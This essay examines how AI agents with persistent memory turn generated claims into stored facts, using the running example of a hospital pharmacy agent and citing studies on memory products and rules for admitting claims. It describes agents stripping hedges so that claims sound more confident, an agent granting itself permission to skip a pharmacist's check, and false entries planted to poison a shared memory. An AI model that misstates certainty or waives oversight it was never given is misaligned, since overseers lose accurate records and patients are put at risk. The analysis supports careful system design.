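# Who decides which AI-generated claims count as fact when AI systems keep and act on what they learn

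## What epistemic authority means, and what changes when an AI system remembers

An epistemic authority is a source that is better placed than you to get at the truth in some domain, and that you recognise as such. Doctors, lawyers and auditors play this part for people who cannot check everything themselves. Many people now put the same questions to AI systems, chiefly large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text of their own. Some of these systems also store what they have produced, build later work on it, and act on the result for days or months. If a system stores a wrong answer and uses it to decide how to act, the error can mislead everyone who depends on that system, not just the person who first read the answer, long after the original conversation has ended. Some person or system therefore has to decide which of these claims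 count as fact.

### Systems that reset and systems that keep what they learn

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools towards a goal, with little human input between steps. The tools might be a web browser, a database or the form a hospital uses to order medicines. Most current agents run on a language model, whose responses depend on its weights, the numbers set during training. The weights ordinarily stay the same while people use the system. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes how models store knowledge of the world in their weights during training, and how users draw it out by asking questions.

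In the usual arrangement an agent receives a task, reasons about it, calls its tools, answers or acts, and then resets. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey that maps 435 works, call this arrangement episodic. Whatever the agent picked up along the way disappears, including the tool outputs it trusted and the sub-goals it dropped. That is wasteful, but it makes safety easier to argue for. If the current prompt is clean and the agent has authorisation for its current tool calls, nothing from an earlier session can push it off course. (The argument leaves out errors in the weights, which every session inherits.)

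The same survey defines an always-on agent as one whose behaviour depends on state it accumulated before the current task. The agent need not run continuously. An assistant that someone starts once a week qualifies if last week's notes affect what it does today. Persistent state is everything such a system carries from one session to the next, such as notes, databases, skills, permissions and changed weights. The term is broader than "memory" in ordinary speech. Ding and colleagues also count lists of open commitments, audit trails and the triggers that determine when an agent acts unprompted. Their examples include a half-completed purchase and a deletion request that has been applied to only some copies of the data.

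Suppose a hospital pharmacy runs an agent of this kind. The agent keeps a shared record of drug interactions, which staff and software on the wards also consult, and it drafts medication orders from that record for a pharmacist to approve. A doctor wants to give a patient two drugs, A and B, and the record has no entry for the pair. The agent searches the literature it can access, finds no warning, and generates the claim that A and B are safe together. If the agent then resets, the claim affects only one draft order, which one pharmacist reviews, and the agent has to search again the next time somebody asks. If the agent instead saves the claim to the shared record, later drafts for A and B start from the assumption that the combination is safe. The pharmacist who approves those drafts sees the entry but not that it rests on a search that found no warning.

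How the claim gets into the record is a separate issue. Where it is stored also matters, because people can inspect some places much more easily than others.

| Where state can live | What it holds | The pharmacy's claim in that form |
|---|---|---|
| Text notes | Sentences in a file that the agent reads when a session starts | A line that reads "A + B: safe together" |
| Retrieval database | Many passages, which software searches for those closest to the question at hand | A passage that comes up for "A with B" and may not come up for a brand name |
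| Knowledge graph | Items and labelled links between them | A "safe with" link between A and B, from which software can derive further links |
| Stored skills | Procedures or code that the agent runs again | An ordering routine that skips the interaction check for this pair |
| Weights | The numbers inside the model | No entry anywhere, only a shift in many numbers that makes "safe" a likelier answer |

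A pharmacist can read a claim in a notes file and delete it, but she cannot do that with a claim stored in a model's weights. A skill may sit in an ordinary text file and look like any other note, but the agent runs it, and the claim inside may never be examined again.

Self-modification is a change a system makes to its own persistent state that alters its later behaviour. Storing a skill can come close to a program rewriting its own code, but adding one line to a notes file also counts if later sessions read the line and act differently because of it. If the pharmacist types the same line herself, the next order comes out the same, but this isn't self-modification because a person made the change.

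Older designs such as Soar and ACT-R, two long-running attempts to model thinking in software, separated facts from rules of procedure and defined explicit operations on each. According to Ding and colleagues, language-model agents have kept the terms but don't enforce the separation, so a lesson about procedure can overwrite a fact, and an expired permission can still be used to authorize an action. This is a broad claim about a whole field, and a careful builder can add the missing barriers by hand, but the pharmacy should not assume they are there.

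### How long and how widely agents now work

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a "50% time horizon" for each model it tests. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an entry for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the company Anthropic, and a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable on the existing tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the result as "at least" 16 hours. The newest detailed figures on how widely agents work are ones Anthropic reported about itself in a September 2026 post. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports from the post that Claude, Anthropic's family of models, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up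 from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that a person gives a general instruction and keeps watch while the AI does most of the task. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Claude did not work with full autonomy in any of the areas measured.

The sixteen hours describe how hard the task is for a person. METR denies that a time horizon is the length of time an agent can act on its own, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Yet Anthropic, in restating the result, wrote that Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours, which invites the reading that METR rules out. The tasks are also tidy ones, mostly in software, with success criteria that a program can check. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, contends that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far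 shorter task lengths in real work, which is much less tidy. He credits METR with working on the gap, and on November 20, 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The scoring result may matter more for the pharmacy than the hours do, because whether an empty search justifies the word "safe" is a question about the quality of an argument, though one that is easier to test than a thesis in philosophy.

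### Who counts as an authority

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) uses the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of epistemic authority. For a source to be an authority for a person in some domain, it must be in a much better position than she is to reach an epistemic goal, such as knowledge or true belief. That position must enable it to help her reach the goal, and it must be prepared to do so. She must also believe that the source meets these conditions.

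The definition is relative to a person, a domain, a time and a goal. On the view that Lange takes from Alvin Goldman, an expert has to be superior to most people in the community. An authority only has to be well ahead of the person who is asking. So the pharmacy's agent can be an authority on drug interactions for a first-year nurse but not for the chief pharmacist, and it can be an authority for the nurse on interactions but not on doses for newborns. A bare "safe" may help her if she wants the right answer, but not if she wants to understand why.

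Epistemic authority is relative to time, and this matters most once a system remembers. The quality of an episodic agent's answers depends on its weights and tools, which change only when somebody changes them. The quality of the pharmacy agent's answers also depends on its record, which changes every day. If a hospital tested the agent in March and found it better placed than its nurses, that result applies to the agent as it was in March. By June the agent may draft from several thousand entries that did not exist at the time of the test, and those entries may have improved or weakened its position.

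Jäger's other demand, that the person recognise the authority correctly, is hard to meet even with human sources. METR spent about 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the headline estimate that, since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted over half of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder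 for others to check. He defended them in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. An outsider therefore has good reason to think METR is better placed to judge than she is, but little means of telling how well it interpreted the evidence.

Whether a machine can be an authority depends on the account of authority. Goldman's, as Lange presents it, requires an authority to have beliefs and to be able to communicate reasons for its judgements. Rico Hauswald's requires only that a source be better placed to provide reliable knowledge. If the pharmacy's agent has no beliefs, it fails Goldman's test however often it is right, but its accuracy alone could be enough to pass Hauswald's.

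Lange sides with Hauswald. He finds it compelling that some AI systems already serve as authorities, and takes this as a reason to reject accounts that require an authority to have beliefs. Others reason in the opposite direction, concluding that AI systems cannot be authorities because they lack beliefs. Lange's argument will not persuade anyone who doesn't share his intuition. A defender of Goldman can reply that a thermometer can tell a patient's temperature better than the nurse can, and that she relies on it as an instrument without considering it an authority. Marchal and colleagues leave the question of belief open and define epistemic agents by what they do. That seems sensible for a hospital, which can count an agent's errors but cannot inspect its beliefs. Goldman's second condition deserves more weight. When a colleague tells the nurse that A and B are safe, she can ask what he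 is basing that on, and "I looked and found nothing" would make her cautious.

### Four things that "fact" runs together

When someone at the hospital calls it a fact that A and B are safe together, they may mean that the claim is true, that evidence supports it, that the record contains it, or that the agent may act on it. Whether it is true depends on how A and B affect patients who take both. Studies and case reports bear on how well supported it is, which is a matter of degree. Checking the database shows whether the claim is recorded there, and the pharmacy's rules determine whether the agent may act on it.

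A claim can be true, supported by evidence, stored, or acted on, and one of these can hold without another. Suppose drugs A and B together cause a dangerous heart rhythm in one patient in 5,000. A study of 300 patients has a (1 − 1/5,000)^300, or about 94%, chance of containing no such case. The study would then give some support to the false claim that the drugs are safe together. If the drugs are safe together, the agent's entry saying so could still be true by luck, because a search that found nothing is not much evidence. An entry can also be stored but marked "unreviewed", so that the agent may show it to a pharmacist but may not draft an order from it. An agent that resets can act on a claim within one session without storing it.

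A database returns false entries as readily as true ones, so good recall guarantees very little. Among other things, Ding and colleagues ask whether each item of state is evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment that the agent can execute. They also ask what permits the item to influence an action, which they call its "authority". Authority in this sense has nothing to do with being well placed to know. Because the ordering software draws on every line in the record, the entry on A and B could have full authority even if it had no epistemic merit.

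An accepted claim is one that a system or institution lets others rely on without checking it again, whether or not it is true. When the pharmacy removes the "unreviewed" mark and the wards begin to order from the entry, the claim becomes accepted, even though nothing about the drugs has changed.

### Facts that people discover and facts that people declare

Drug interactions are facts that people discover, so no director, committee or agent can make A and B safe together by saying so. Even if everyone in the hospital believed they were safe, the one patient in 5,000 would still be in danger. A permission, however, can be created by declaration. If the director of pharmacy has the standing to decide who may approve orders at night, and declares that the night pharmacist may do so without a second signature, the night pharmacist then has that permission. A study might show that the rule is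 unwise, but it couldn't show that the director is mistaken about whether the night pharmacist has permission.

A record can still be wrong about a declared fact. It may list a permission that nobody gave, or one that the director withdrew on Friday. Ding and colleagues mention a stored credential that keeps granting access long after the user meant it to expire. Correcting such a record requires finding out what the person with standing declared, and when.

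A record can be misread when it holds both sorts of fact in the same format. Suppose the hospital's drugs committee approves A and B for joint use. "Approved" is a declared fact and "safe" is not, but a hurried entry that reads "A + B: OK" could mean either. The committee may be badly placed to judge the chemistry and still be the only body that can get the claim accepted in that hospital. If it is wrong, the approval stands until the committee, or somebody above it, withdraws it.

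The opposite confusion is more dangerous in an agent that learns from its own history. Suppose the pharmacist has approved the last 200 drafts for some class of drug without changing any, and the agent records that "orders of this class need no check". The approvals are strong evidence that the pharmacist would approve the next draft unchanged, but they don't give the agent permission to skip the check, and neither would 2,000 approvals. Only the director, or someone the director has given that power, can waive the check.

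## How a generated claim becomes a stored one

Software usually writes an entry such as "orders of this class need no check" into a record in several steps. It reads a conversation or a search result, picks out individual claims, sorts them, and compares them with existing entries. Later it may merge entries, and it has to find the right one when a question comes up. At each step, a language model, a fixed rule, the user, or the operator (the company or hospital that runs the agent) determines the outcome.

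### The write path in one product

The internet company Cloudflare sells a memory service that developers can attach to their own agents. Cloudflare's *How Agent Memory works* describes the path from conversation to answer.

| Step | What happens | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | An application sends a conversation to the service, which also keeps the raw messages word for word | The developer of the application |
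| Extraction | A model picks out items that can each stand alone, with a summary and supporting content | A language model |
| Classification | Each item gets a type (fact, event, instruction or task), a topic key and search terms | Presumably a language model; Cloudflare does not specify |
| Removal of duplicates | The service compares each item with the current batch and with stored entries | A fixed rule for identical messages; otherwise unspecified |
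| Replacement | A newer fact or instruction supersedes an older one with the same topic key | A fixed rule |
| Retrieval | Several searches run at once, the service ranks the results, and a model writes an answer from the best ones | The service's ranking and a language model |

Users of the finished agent have no step in this process unless the developer adds one. None of Cloudflare's four types is for a claim that somebody only suspects. The summary can still contain the word "may", but its label will be "fact", which Cloudflare defines as stable knowledge about a person, project or tool.

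The replacement rule makes the newest entry current, regardless of the evidence for it. That works for Cloudflare's own example, "editor preference", because a user's latest statement is the best evidence of what she prefers. In a pharmacy, an agent could replace a finding from a trial of 3,000 patients that it read on Monday with one from a single case report that it read on Tuesday. The older entry stays in the history, but recall returns the newer one. The rule applies only if both entries have the same topic key. If one has the key "A with B" and the other "heart rhythm", both stay current and may contradict each other.

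Cloudflare searches the raw messages as well as the extracted entries, so recall can return the original wording if it ranks high enough. Cloudflare lists no separate step for consolidation (rewriting many entries into fewer, shorter ones).

Other systems do consolidate their memory. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes a design that does this in idle periods through nine stages, seven of which run without a language model. One fixed rule raises the confidence score of facts that the agent has recalled and used, and another archives facts whose score falls below 0.1. But use is weak evidence that a fact is true. If the pharmacy's entry on A and B is false but the agent drafts from it every week, a rule like the first would raise the entry's confidence score even though nobody had tested it.

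### Who starts the write in the large assistants

Most users encounter long-term memory in consumer assistants, where it is usually on by default. According to *FORGETMENOT* (2026), this is true of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Replika, but not of Mistral's assistant. Some of these products store separate facts, some search earlier conversations, and some do both. Users may or may not be able to see the stored facts.

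OpenAI's memory FAQ, as quoted in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) from around February 2026, tells users "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". OpenAI's documentation also states that ChatGPT may save useful details "without you needing to ask", which *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) contrasts with the promise of control. In practice, ChatGPT saves most memories without being asked. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* traces 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates in ChatGPT logs to a direct command from the user and the rest to automatic extraction. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* reports that ChatGPT started 96% of entries by itself. That figure counts only phrases that signal a command as requests, so it leaves out hints, but hints would have to be very common to change the overall result.

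Frazier and Joseph (2025), in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, expect that if a system asked permission after every message before saving information, users would tire of the prompts and agree to everything, as many do with cookies.

Products differ in what they let users check afterwards. TinyFish reports that ChatGPT now has a Memory Sources control, which lists past chats that contributed to an answer, though OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete. Gemini may show the word "Personalizing" while it draws on earlier conversations, and Google's help page suggests asking Gemini whether it used them, a check that relies on the system's own report. GitHub's Copilot Memory cites the code behind each stored item, but any contributor with write access and memory enabled can start work that creates an item for other people's agents to use.

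Even users who can read the whole store see only its current contents. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) points out that they cannot see what the system discarded or whether it ever reinforced an entry. A pharmacist who read "A + B: safe together" could not tell from the store that the entry once included the word "may".

### Three rewrites in the pharmacy

Suppose a later search by the pharmacy's agent finds one case report on A and B, from 2019. The agent extracts a claim from the report, merges it with a note that an earlier search found no warning, and shortens the result to fit on one line of a ward display.

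- **Case report:** "One patient appeared to tolerate A with B for six weeks, but we did not monitor heart rhythm throughout."
- **First rewrite, extraction:** "A 2019 case report describes a patient who appeared to tolerate A with B."
- **Second rewrite, consolidation:** "A and B tolerated together; no warnings in the literature."
- **Third rewrite, shortening:** "A + B: safe together."

Each version looks reasonable next to the one before it. The first omits the six weeks and the gap in monitoring. The second does the most damage because it drops the date, the source and the mention of a single patient, and combines two weak pieces of evidence into what sounds like a review of the research. The third adds a conclusion that neither source contained. *MemGuard* (2026) classes such errors as inferences stored as facts, and distinguishes them from entries that a memory system invented.

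In *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), Kwon explains why shortening removes hedges, attributions and dates in particular. Designers tune memory systems for small size, speed and good retrieval, and all three goals favour dropping words that do not carry the answer.

### What experiments have measured

Kwon's *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tests two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, which turn conversations into standalone facts, against a control that stores every turn verbatim. Kwon planted hedged remarks such as "a user mentioned Alice was promoted". Both products rewrote all ten into confident statements that Alice had administrator rights, and the control rewrote none. (The wording matters because the agents that read the entries then granted access according to how confident the phrasing was, whatever source it named.)

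This can go wrong without an attacker. Both products stored the correction when the conversation mentioned that Alice had lost her rights, but when she had lost them in a session the products never saw, both kept the flat statement in all four test sessions. Kwon built these few cases by hand, so they show that ordinary products can do this, but not how often they do it in normal use. For a rate, Kwon cites a blind-labelled set of memory writes, in which 55% of those drawn from conversational hearsay lost the claim's original standing, compared with 7% of those drawn from business email. Medical case reports are neither hearsay nor business email, though their formal style may make them more like the email.

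A program can compare an entry with its source and look for missing details. *FACTWASH* (2026), also by Kwon, lists several checks, including ones for a dropped denial, condition, hedge, attribution or date. Kwon predicted that the checks for denials, conditions and dates would work on new kinds of text, because writers express these with a small set of words. Writers can hedge or attribute a claim in many more ways, and the checks for dropped hedges and attributions catch only about half of them.

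So Kwon tried changing how the system first writes the claim. Kwon stored sixty claims twice, once with the doubt in brackets and once with it in a labelled field, such as "CERTAINTY: rumor". A model then had to compress eight notes into 25 words, or into 12. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the doubt in 30.3% of the labelled notes and 14.4% of the bracketed ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 56.1% and 40.8%. Making the bracketed remark longer did not help. Kwon chose such tight word limits because the strongest model lost nothing in either format under looser ones. Kwon also reports that an earlier run on ten claims gave the opposite result. The finding would be more secure if somebody else repeated it with another company's models, because Claude models did both the compressing and the judging.

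*Remembered as Brief* (2026) reports related losses. Five models wrote notes on chats in which the user made a passing remark about, for instance, being anxious. Between 78% and 100% of the notes mentioned the subject, compared with at most 5% when the chat contained no such remark. Mentioning a subject is not the same as diagnosing the user, but the paper concludes that every model turned a single remark into a lasting trait.

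Notes can also fail to show who proposed something and whether anyone agreed. Chen, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), using pairs of conversation histories in which an assistant makes the same proposal. In one the user accepts, and in the other she moves on without answering. An agent passes only if it later acts on the proposal in the first case and asks in the second. Across four common memory systems and four models, no combination passed more than 23% of the pairs. Agents given the full dialogue passed at most 14%, so the way notes are written is not the only cause. In the pharmacy, the agent might suggest treating the combination of A and B as routine, and the pharmacist might move on to another question without answering. The record might later list the suggestion as her instruction.

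### When the rewriting goes on for months

The pharmacy's claim went through three rewrites, but an agent that runs for months may rewrite its memory hundreds of times. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors grow faster than the number of irreversible summaries, because a stored mistake influences which passages the system retrieves for the next summary. It predicts that errors stay roughly flat if the system keeps raw copies and can go back to them. Standard memory benchmarks do not follow a memory store through many rounds of summarizing.

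*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment that separates the effect of rewriting a memory from the effect of bad input. GPT-5.4 first solved all 19 abstract puzzles it was given without any memory. It then built a memory from correct solutions to those puzzles, consolidating the memory as it went. Its accuracy on the same puzzles fell sharply, even though no false information had come from outside.

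Sometimes whether a claim is kept depends only on its position in the text. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) tracks one line in a growing summary, about a user's loyalty to a skincare brand. In session 8 the line began at word 136 of 340. By session 30 it had moved to word 1,164 of 1,255, and within five more sessions it was gone, because the software shortened every over-long summary by cutting from the end. A warning about A and B could disappear from the pharmacy's record in the same way.

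Labels don't protect a claim unless every later stage copies them. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports that its system's merging stage rebuilt each entry's labels from a fixed list and silently dropped the rest, including the count of how much support a guideline had. The system now has an automatic test for this. *MEMOIR* (2026) accepts a merge only if at least 60% of a panel of model judges find that the merged text lost nothing, at least 45% of the content words survive, and the new text is no longer than 90% of the old. The word-survival check would do little to protect a hedge, since some lists of common words that such counts skip include words like "may", so the judges would have to notice if one was lost.

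Keeping the raw history avoids much of this loss, and on many tests it also works better. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) traced sampled facts into several memory systems. MemoryOS kept 98.4% of them without loss, and Memory-R2 kept 72.6%. On a test of long conversations with GPT-5.6 Luna, plain search over the raw text answered 90% of questions correctly, while the best of eleven dedicated memory systems answered 84%. On a harder test, two of the eleven beat plain search. Some systems had kept the facts but scattered or reworded them, which made them harder to find by search.

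Yet an agent that rereads its full history can bring rejected hypotheses and outdated figures back into later calculations, as happened in the scientific tasks of *EarthVerse* (2026). Heavy compression often separated numbers from their sources. Agents with a long but limited history scored 13.66 points higher than agents with heavily compressed histories and 5.27 points higher than agents that kept everything. *EarthVerse* recommends keeping a short list of current claims, each linked to its source and its unresolved conflicts, and archiving replaced values. In the pharmacy, the ward display would show a one-line entry that links to the case report.

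### Six questions about a stored entry

Ding and colleagues, whose survey supplied the definition of an always-on agent, propose six questions to ask about any stored item, and the pharmacy's finished entry does badly on all six.

The entry's *authority*, meaning whatever permits it to influence an action, comes only from being in the record. *Scope* is who may use the item, for which tasks and for how long, and a report on one patient now covers every ward. *Mutability* is whether the item can be revised, replaced, locked or left to fade. Under a newest-wins rule, the next note on the topic, good or bad, would replace this one. The entry has lost its *provenance*, the record of where a claim came from and what was done to it. *Recoverability* is whether the hospital could undo what followed from the entry, and nobody noted which orders relied on it. *Actionability* is what kind of thing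 the item is, and the entry works as a policy even though the case report was evidence.

The answers depend on one another. For example, nobody can tell whether the entry deserves its authority without knowing its provenance. Ding and colleagues write each item as a record with eight fields: the content, one field for each of the six questions, and a time. They find that most memory systems explicitly represent only the content.

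The survey also describes a life cycle of ten stages, in which an agent observes, writes, validates, organises, retrieves, acts, updates, forgets, audits and rolls back. Each of the 435 works surveyed could count towards several stages. Retrieval appears in 269 works and writing in 200, but auditing appears in only 88, validation in 87, forgetting in 66 and rollback in 27. Of the six questions, mutability comes up most often, in 160 works, and authority least often, in 72.

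These counts are rough. The labels come from one round of coding. A second coder labelled 236 of the works without seeing the first results, and the two agreed on 82% of the stage labels and 74% of the labels for the six questions. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when coders agree perfectly, was 0.58 for the stages and 0.44 for the questions, both moderate. The collection is not exhaustive and relies heavily on recent preprints. Later searches targeted work on governance and repair, so neglect of those topics is unlikely to explain the gap, although the searches may have missed work that uses different vocabulary. Paper counts are also weak evidence about products. Cloudflare, for example, keeps superseded versions whether or not researchers write about it.

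Ding and colleagues partly accept the objection that this neglect is sensible because much of what agents store is disposable and easy to overwrite. They agree for state that really is short-lived, but not for state that a system both keeps and uses for consequential decisions, such as the pharmacy's record.

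## Tests for letting a claim into memory

The pharmacy could have kept "A + B: safe together" out of its record at the validation stage, which few of the works in Ding and colleagues' survey address. Admission is the decision to let a claim into memory as something that others may rely on. In many systems, any agent with write authority (the right to add or change entries) admits a claim simply by writing it. A hospital can instead require a proposed claim to pass a test before it enters the record.

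Suppose the agent proposes the claim "A and B are safe together" and cites three web pages. One is from a drug-information site, one is a newsletter that copied the site's sentence word for word, and one is a blog that paraphrased it. Nothing in the record contradicts them. Whether the claim enters memory depends on the rule for admitting claims.

| Rule | Procedure | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|---|
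| Accept all | Write every proposed claim to the record | It enters |
| Majority vote | Count the sources for and against, and admit the claim if more support it | It enters, three to none |
| Model as judge | Show a language model the claim, its sources and related entries, and ask for a decision | It depends on the model |
| Independent sources only | Merge sources that copy one another, then require at least two | It stays out if the software spots both copies, and enters if it misses the blog |
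| Source type | Require a current source of an approved type, such as an official register, and no contradiction | It stays out, because all three are ordinary web pages |
| Human confirmation | Hold the claim until a person approves it | It waits for the pharmacist |

### Why copies mislead

Suppose "safe" and "not safe" are equally likely before any source reports, and each source is right 80% of the time, whichever is true. A source will then report "safe" with probability 0.8 if the drugs are safe and 0.2 if they are not. A "safe" report is four times as likely if the drugs are safe, so it raises the odds that they are safe from 1:1 to 4:1.

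If three sources each checked a claim independently, and each report multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4, then even odds become 64 to 1, or a probability of 98.5%. If two of the sources copied the third, they would have repeated its answer whether it was right or wrong, so their reports add no evidence and the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%. A system that counts the copies as independent reports will estimate that it is wrong in one of every 65 such cases, when it is actually wrong in one of every five.

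The mistake can also reverse a decision. If only one in ten claims of this sort is true, the odds start at 1 to 9. Three independent reports raise them to 64 to 9, a probability of about 88%. One report and two copies raise them only to 4 to 9, or about 31%. A hospital that admits any claim more likely to be true than false should then refuse it, but would accept it if it counted the copies as independent reports.

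Many real sources fall between copying and independence. Say the newsletter and the blog each repeat the site without checking half the time and investigate for themselves the other half. If the site correctly said the drugs are safe, the newsletter agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If the site was wrong, the newsletter agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Its agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the drugs are safe by 1.5, and the three reports together give odds of 9 to 1. A rule that sorts sources into "copy" and "independent" will give sources like these too little or too much weight.

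### What happened when six agents shared a record

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests such rules on teams of agents. In its Correlated Promotion Benchmark, published in September, six agents share a memory for six rounds. In each round, the agents receive documents, read the shared entries, and propose one-sentence claims, citing their sources. A rule then admits each claim, requests more evidence, keeps the claim private or abstains. Only admitted claims reach the other agents. At the end, a separate model with no documents of its own answers a question using the shared memory.

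One scenario concerns who heads an invented county board. In round two, one agent reads a web page that names Petra Kyle, and another reads one that names Maro Dain. In round four, a register document confirms Kyle. Other scenarios give an agent a claim with or without separate support, add background facts that a later document depends on, or supply two sources, one of which may be a copy.

Li and colleagues ran 100 configurations of these scenarios with each of four model families. In the table below, the left number in each cell is the percentage of false proposals the rule admitted, and the right is the percentage of true ones. The last column shows how often the final reader answered falsely and how often it answered correctly when the scenario had a true answer, each as a range across the four families.

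| Rule | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Claude Opus 5 | Reader false / correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 32–47 / 65–77 |
| Majority vote | 100 / 96.4 | 64.9 / 45.9 | 10.8 / 10.0 | 67.2 / 52.9 | 34–45 / 62–77 |
| Model as judge | 100 / 100 | 98.8 / 97.5 | 32.5 / 32.3 | 47.3 / 43.5 | 19–45 / 40–78 |
| Independent sources only | 30.6 / 12.7 | 25.8 / 12.3 | 11.9 / 5.1 | 25.0 / 10.8 | 11–18 / 17 |
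| Source type | 16.1 / 48.1 | 14.5 / 46.3 | 13.7 / 13.3 | 12.0 / 34.8 | 6–9 / 58–65 |

Majority voting hardly helped. In this version of the rule, a single supporting source was enough if nothing visible contradicted it, and agents tended to cite the document that supported their claim without showing the one that didn't. The vote rejected 89% of the false proposals from Llama's agents, yet the reader consulted the memory while a false entry was available 98% as often as when every proposal was accepted. Llama's agents kept repeating the same falsehoods, and one admitted copy was enough to mislead everyone who read it later.

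The judges varied with the model. Qwen admitted everything its own agents proposed. Llama and Claude each cut the reader's exposure to false entries by about half, but they refused true claims at nearly the same rate as false ones. In a separate test on 400 cases built from public fact-checking data, Claude wrongly admitted 7.7% of the claims it should have held back, against 22.8% to 28.5% for the smaller models. It also had the lowest overall accuracy, 41%, because it kept more than half of all claims private. Two simple statistical models trained on the same kind of cases reached about 65%, and the best fixed rule only 37%. (The correct answer in that test was whatever a rule requiring two independent sources would have decided, so a high score means agreement with that rule.)

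Requiring independent sources kept out most false claims, but it kept out an even larger share of true ones. Much true information reaches a team through only one document, so the rule rejects it. The reader gave few false answers mostly because little information had been let into memory.

Two existing products did no better at telling true claims from false. Mem0, one of the memory products that Kwon tested, merged duplicates, so a false claim took up less space but stayed in memory. A-MemGuard, a defence that compares a claim with its sources and with neighbouring entries, refused between 0% and 18% of false claims. Each false claim came with a document that supported it, so there was no inconsistency to detect.

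When memory held a false entry and no true entry to compete with it, the reader repeated the false one in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the family, over 553 questions. This is largely because its instructions described the entries as "vetted beliefs" and told it to use nothing else. It followed them closely, answering "unknown" all 1,551 times that the rule had admitted nothing. The figure therefore applies to designs in which a later agent has no other source and the admission rule is the last check. It doesn't measure how readily models accept false claims in general. The pharmacy's ordering software has no other source, but a nurse might remember something that makes her doubt the entry.

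Having a true entry beside the false one helped a good deal. The reader gave only the false answer to 15% of 160 questions, though it gave both answers to another 46. When three or more false entries stood against one true entry, the share of purely false answers went back up to 42%, but this is based on only 24 questions. All of these cases came from the scenarios in which a register document later confirmed the truth. They suggest that a pharmacy should keep conflicting evidence visible, since a rule that silently replaces the older entry would remove this protection.

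#### Why the source-type rule did best, and what defeats it

The source-type rule admitted few false claims and still left the reader with enough to answer most questions. But it had an advantage in the county board scenario, where only the true name eventually appears in a register document, so a rule that waits for one will tend to be right. The reader answered correctly 90% of the time in scenarios of this kind and in those about separate support, but never in scenarios that depended on background facts from ordinary sources.

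Li and colleagues then tested misleading labels. They gave one agent a false claim and a copy of it that was reworded and labeled as a different type of source. The percentages below show how often the agent repeated the false claim.

| Rule | Word-for-word copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy labelled as a register document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all | 95 | 85 | 85 |
| Majority vote | 88 | 85 | 78 |
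| Model as judge | 63 | 67 | 73 |
| Independent sources only | 0 | 68 | 75 |
| Source type | 0 | 0 | 70 |

The rule for independent sources compared texts by surface similarity, so paraphrasing one source made it look like two. The source-type rule didn't check for copies. It refused the web pages solely because of their type, and one false label raised the rate at which the reader repeated the falsehood from 0% to 70%. In a hospital, the protection would therefore depend on who assigns the type. A list of approved publishers kept by the pharmacy is much harder to get around than a label supplied by the document, although a mistaken article from an approved journal would pass either way.

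Better detection of copies solves only part of this problem. Li and colleagues gave one version of the independence rule the true history of every source, which no real system would have. It refused every copy, reworded or not, even when the claim was true. But when two sources separately made the same claim, it admitted the claim in 95% of configurations if the claim was false and 90% if it was true. The rule can establish that there were two separate reports, but whether they give odds of 16 to 1 or something far weaker depends on how often such sources are right.

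Agents that read the shared memory repeat what they find there, which could in principle make a claim look better supported than it is. When Li and colleagues stopped Claude's agents from reading it, the number of proposals fell from 8.3 to 2.2 per configuration, but false entries fell only from 28 to 27 over 60 configurations. The rule in that trial accepted everything, so repeating a claim could not make it more likely to be accepted. Nobody has yet run the same comparison with a rule that counts supporters, where repetition would matter most.

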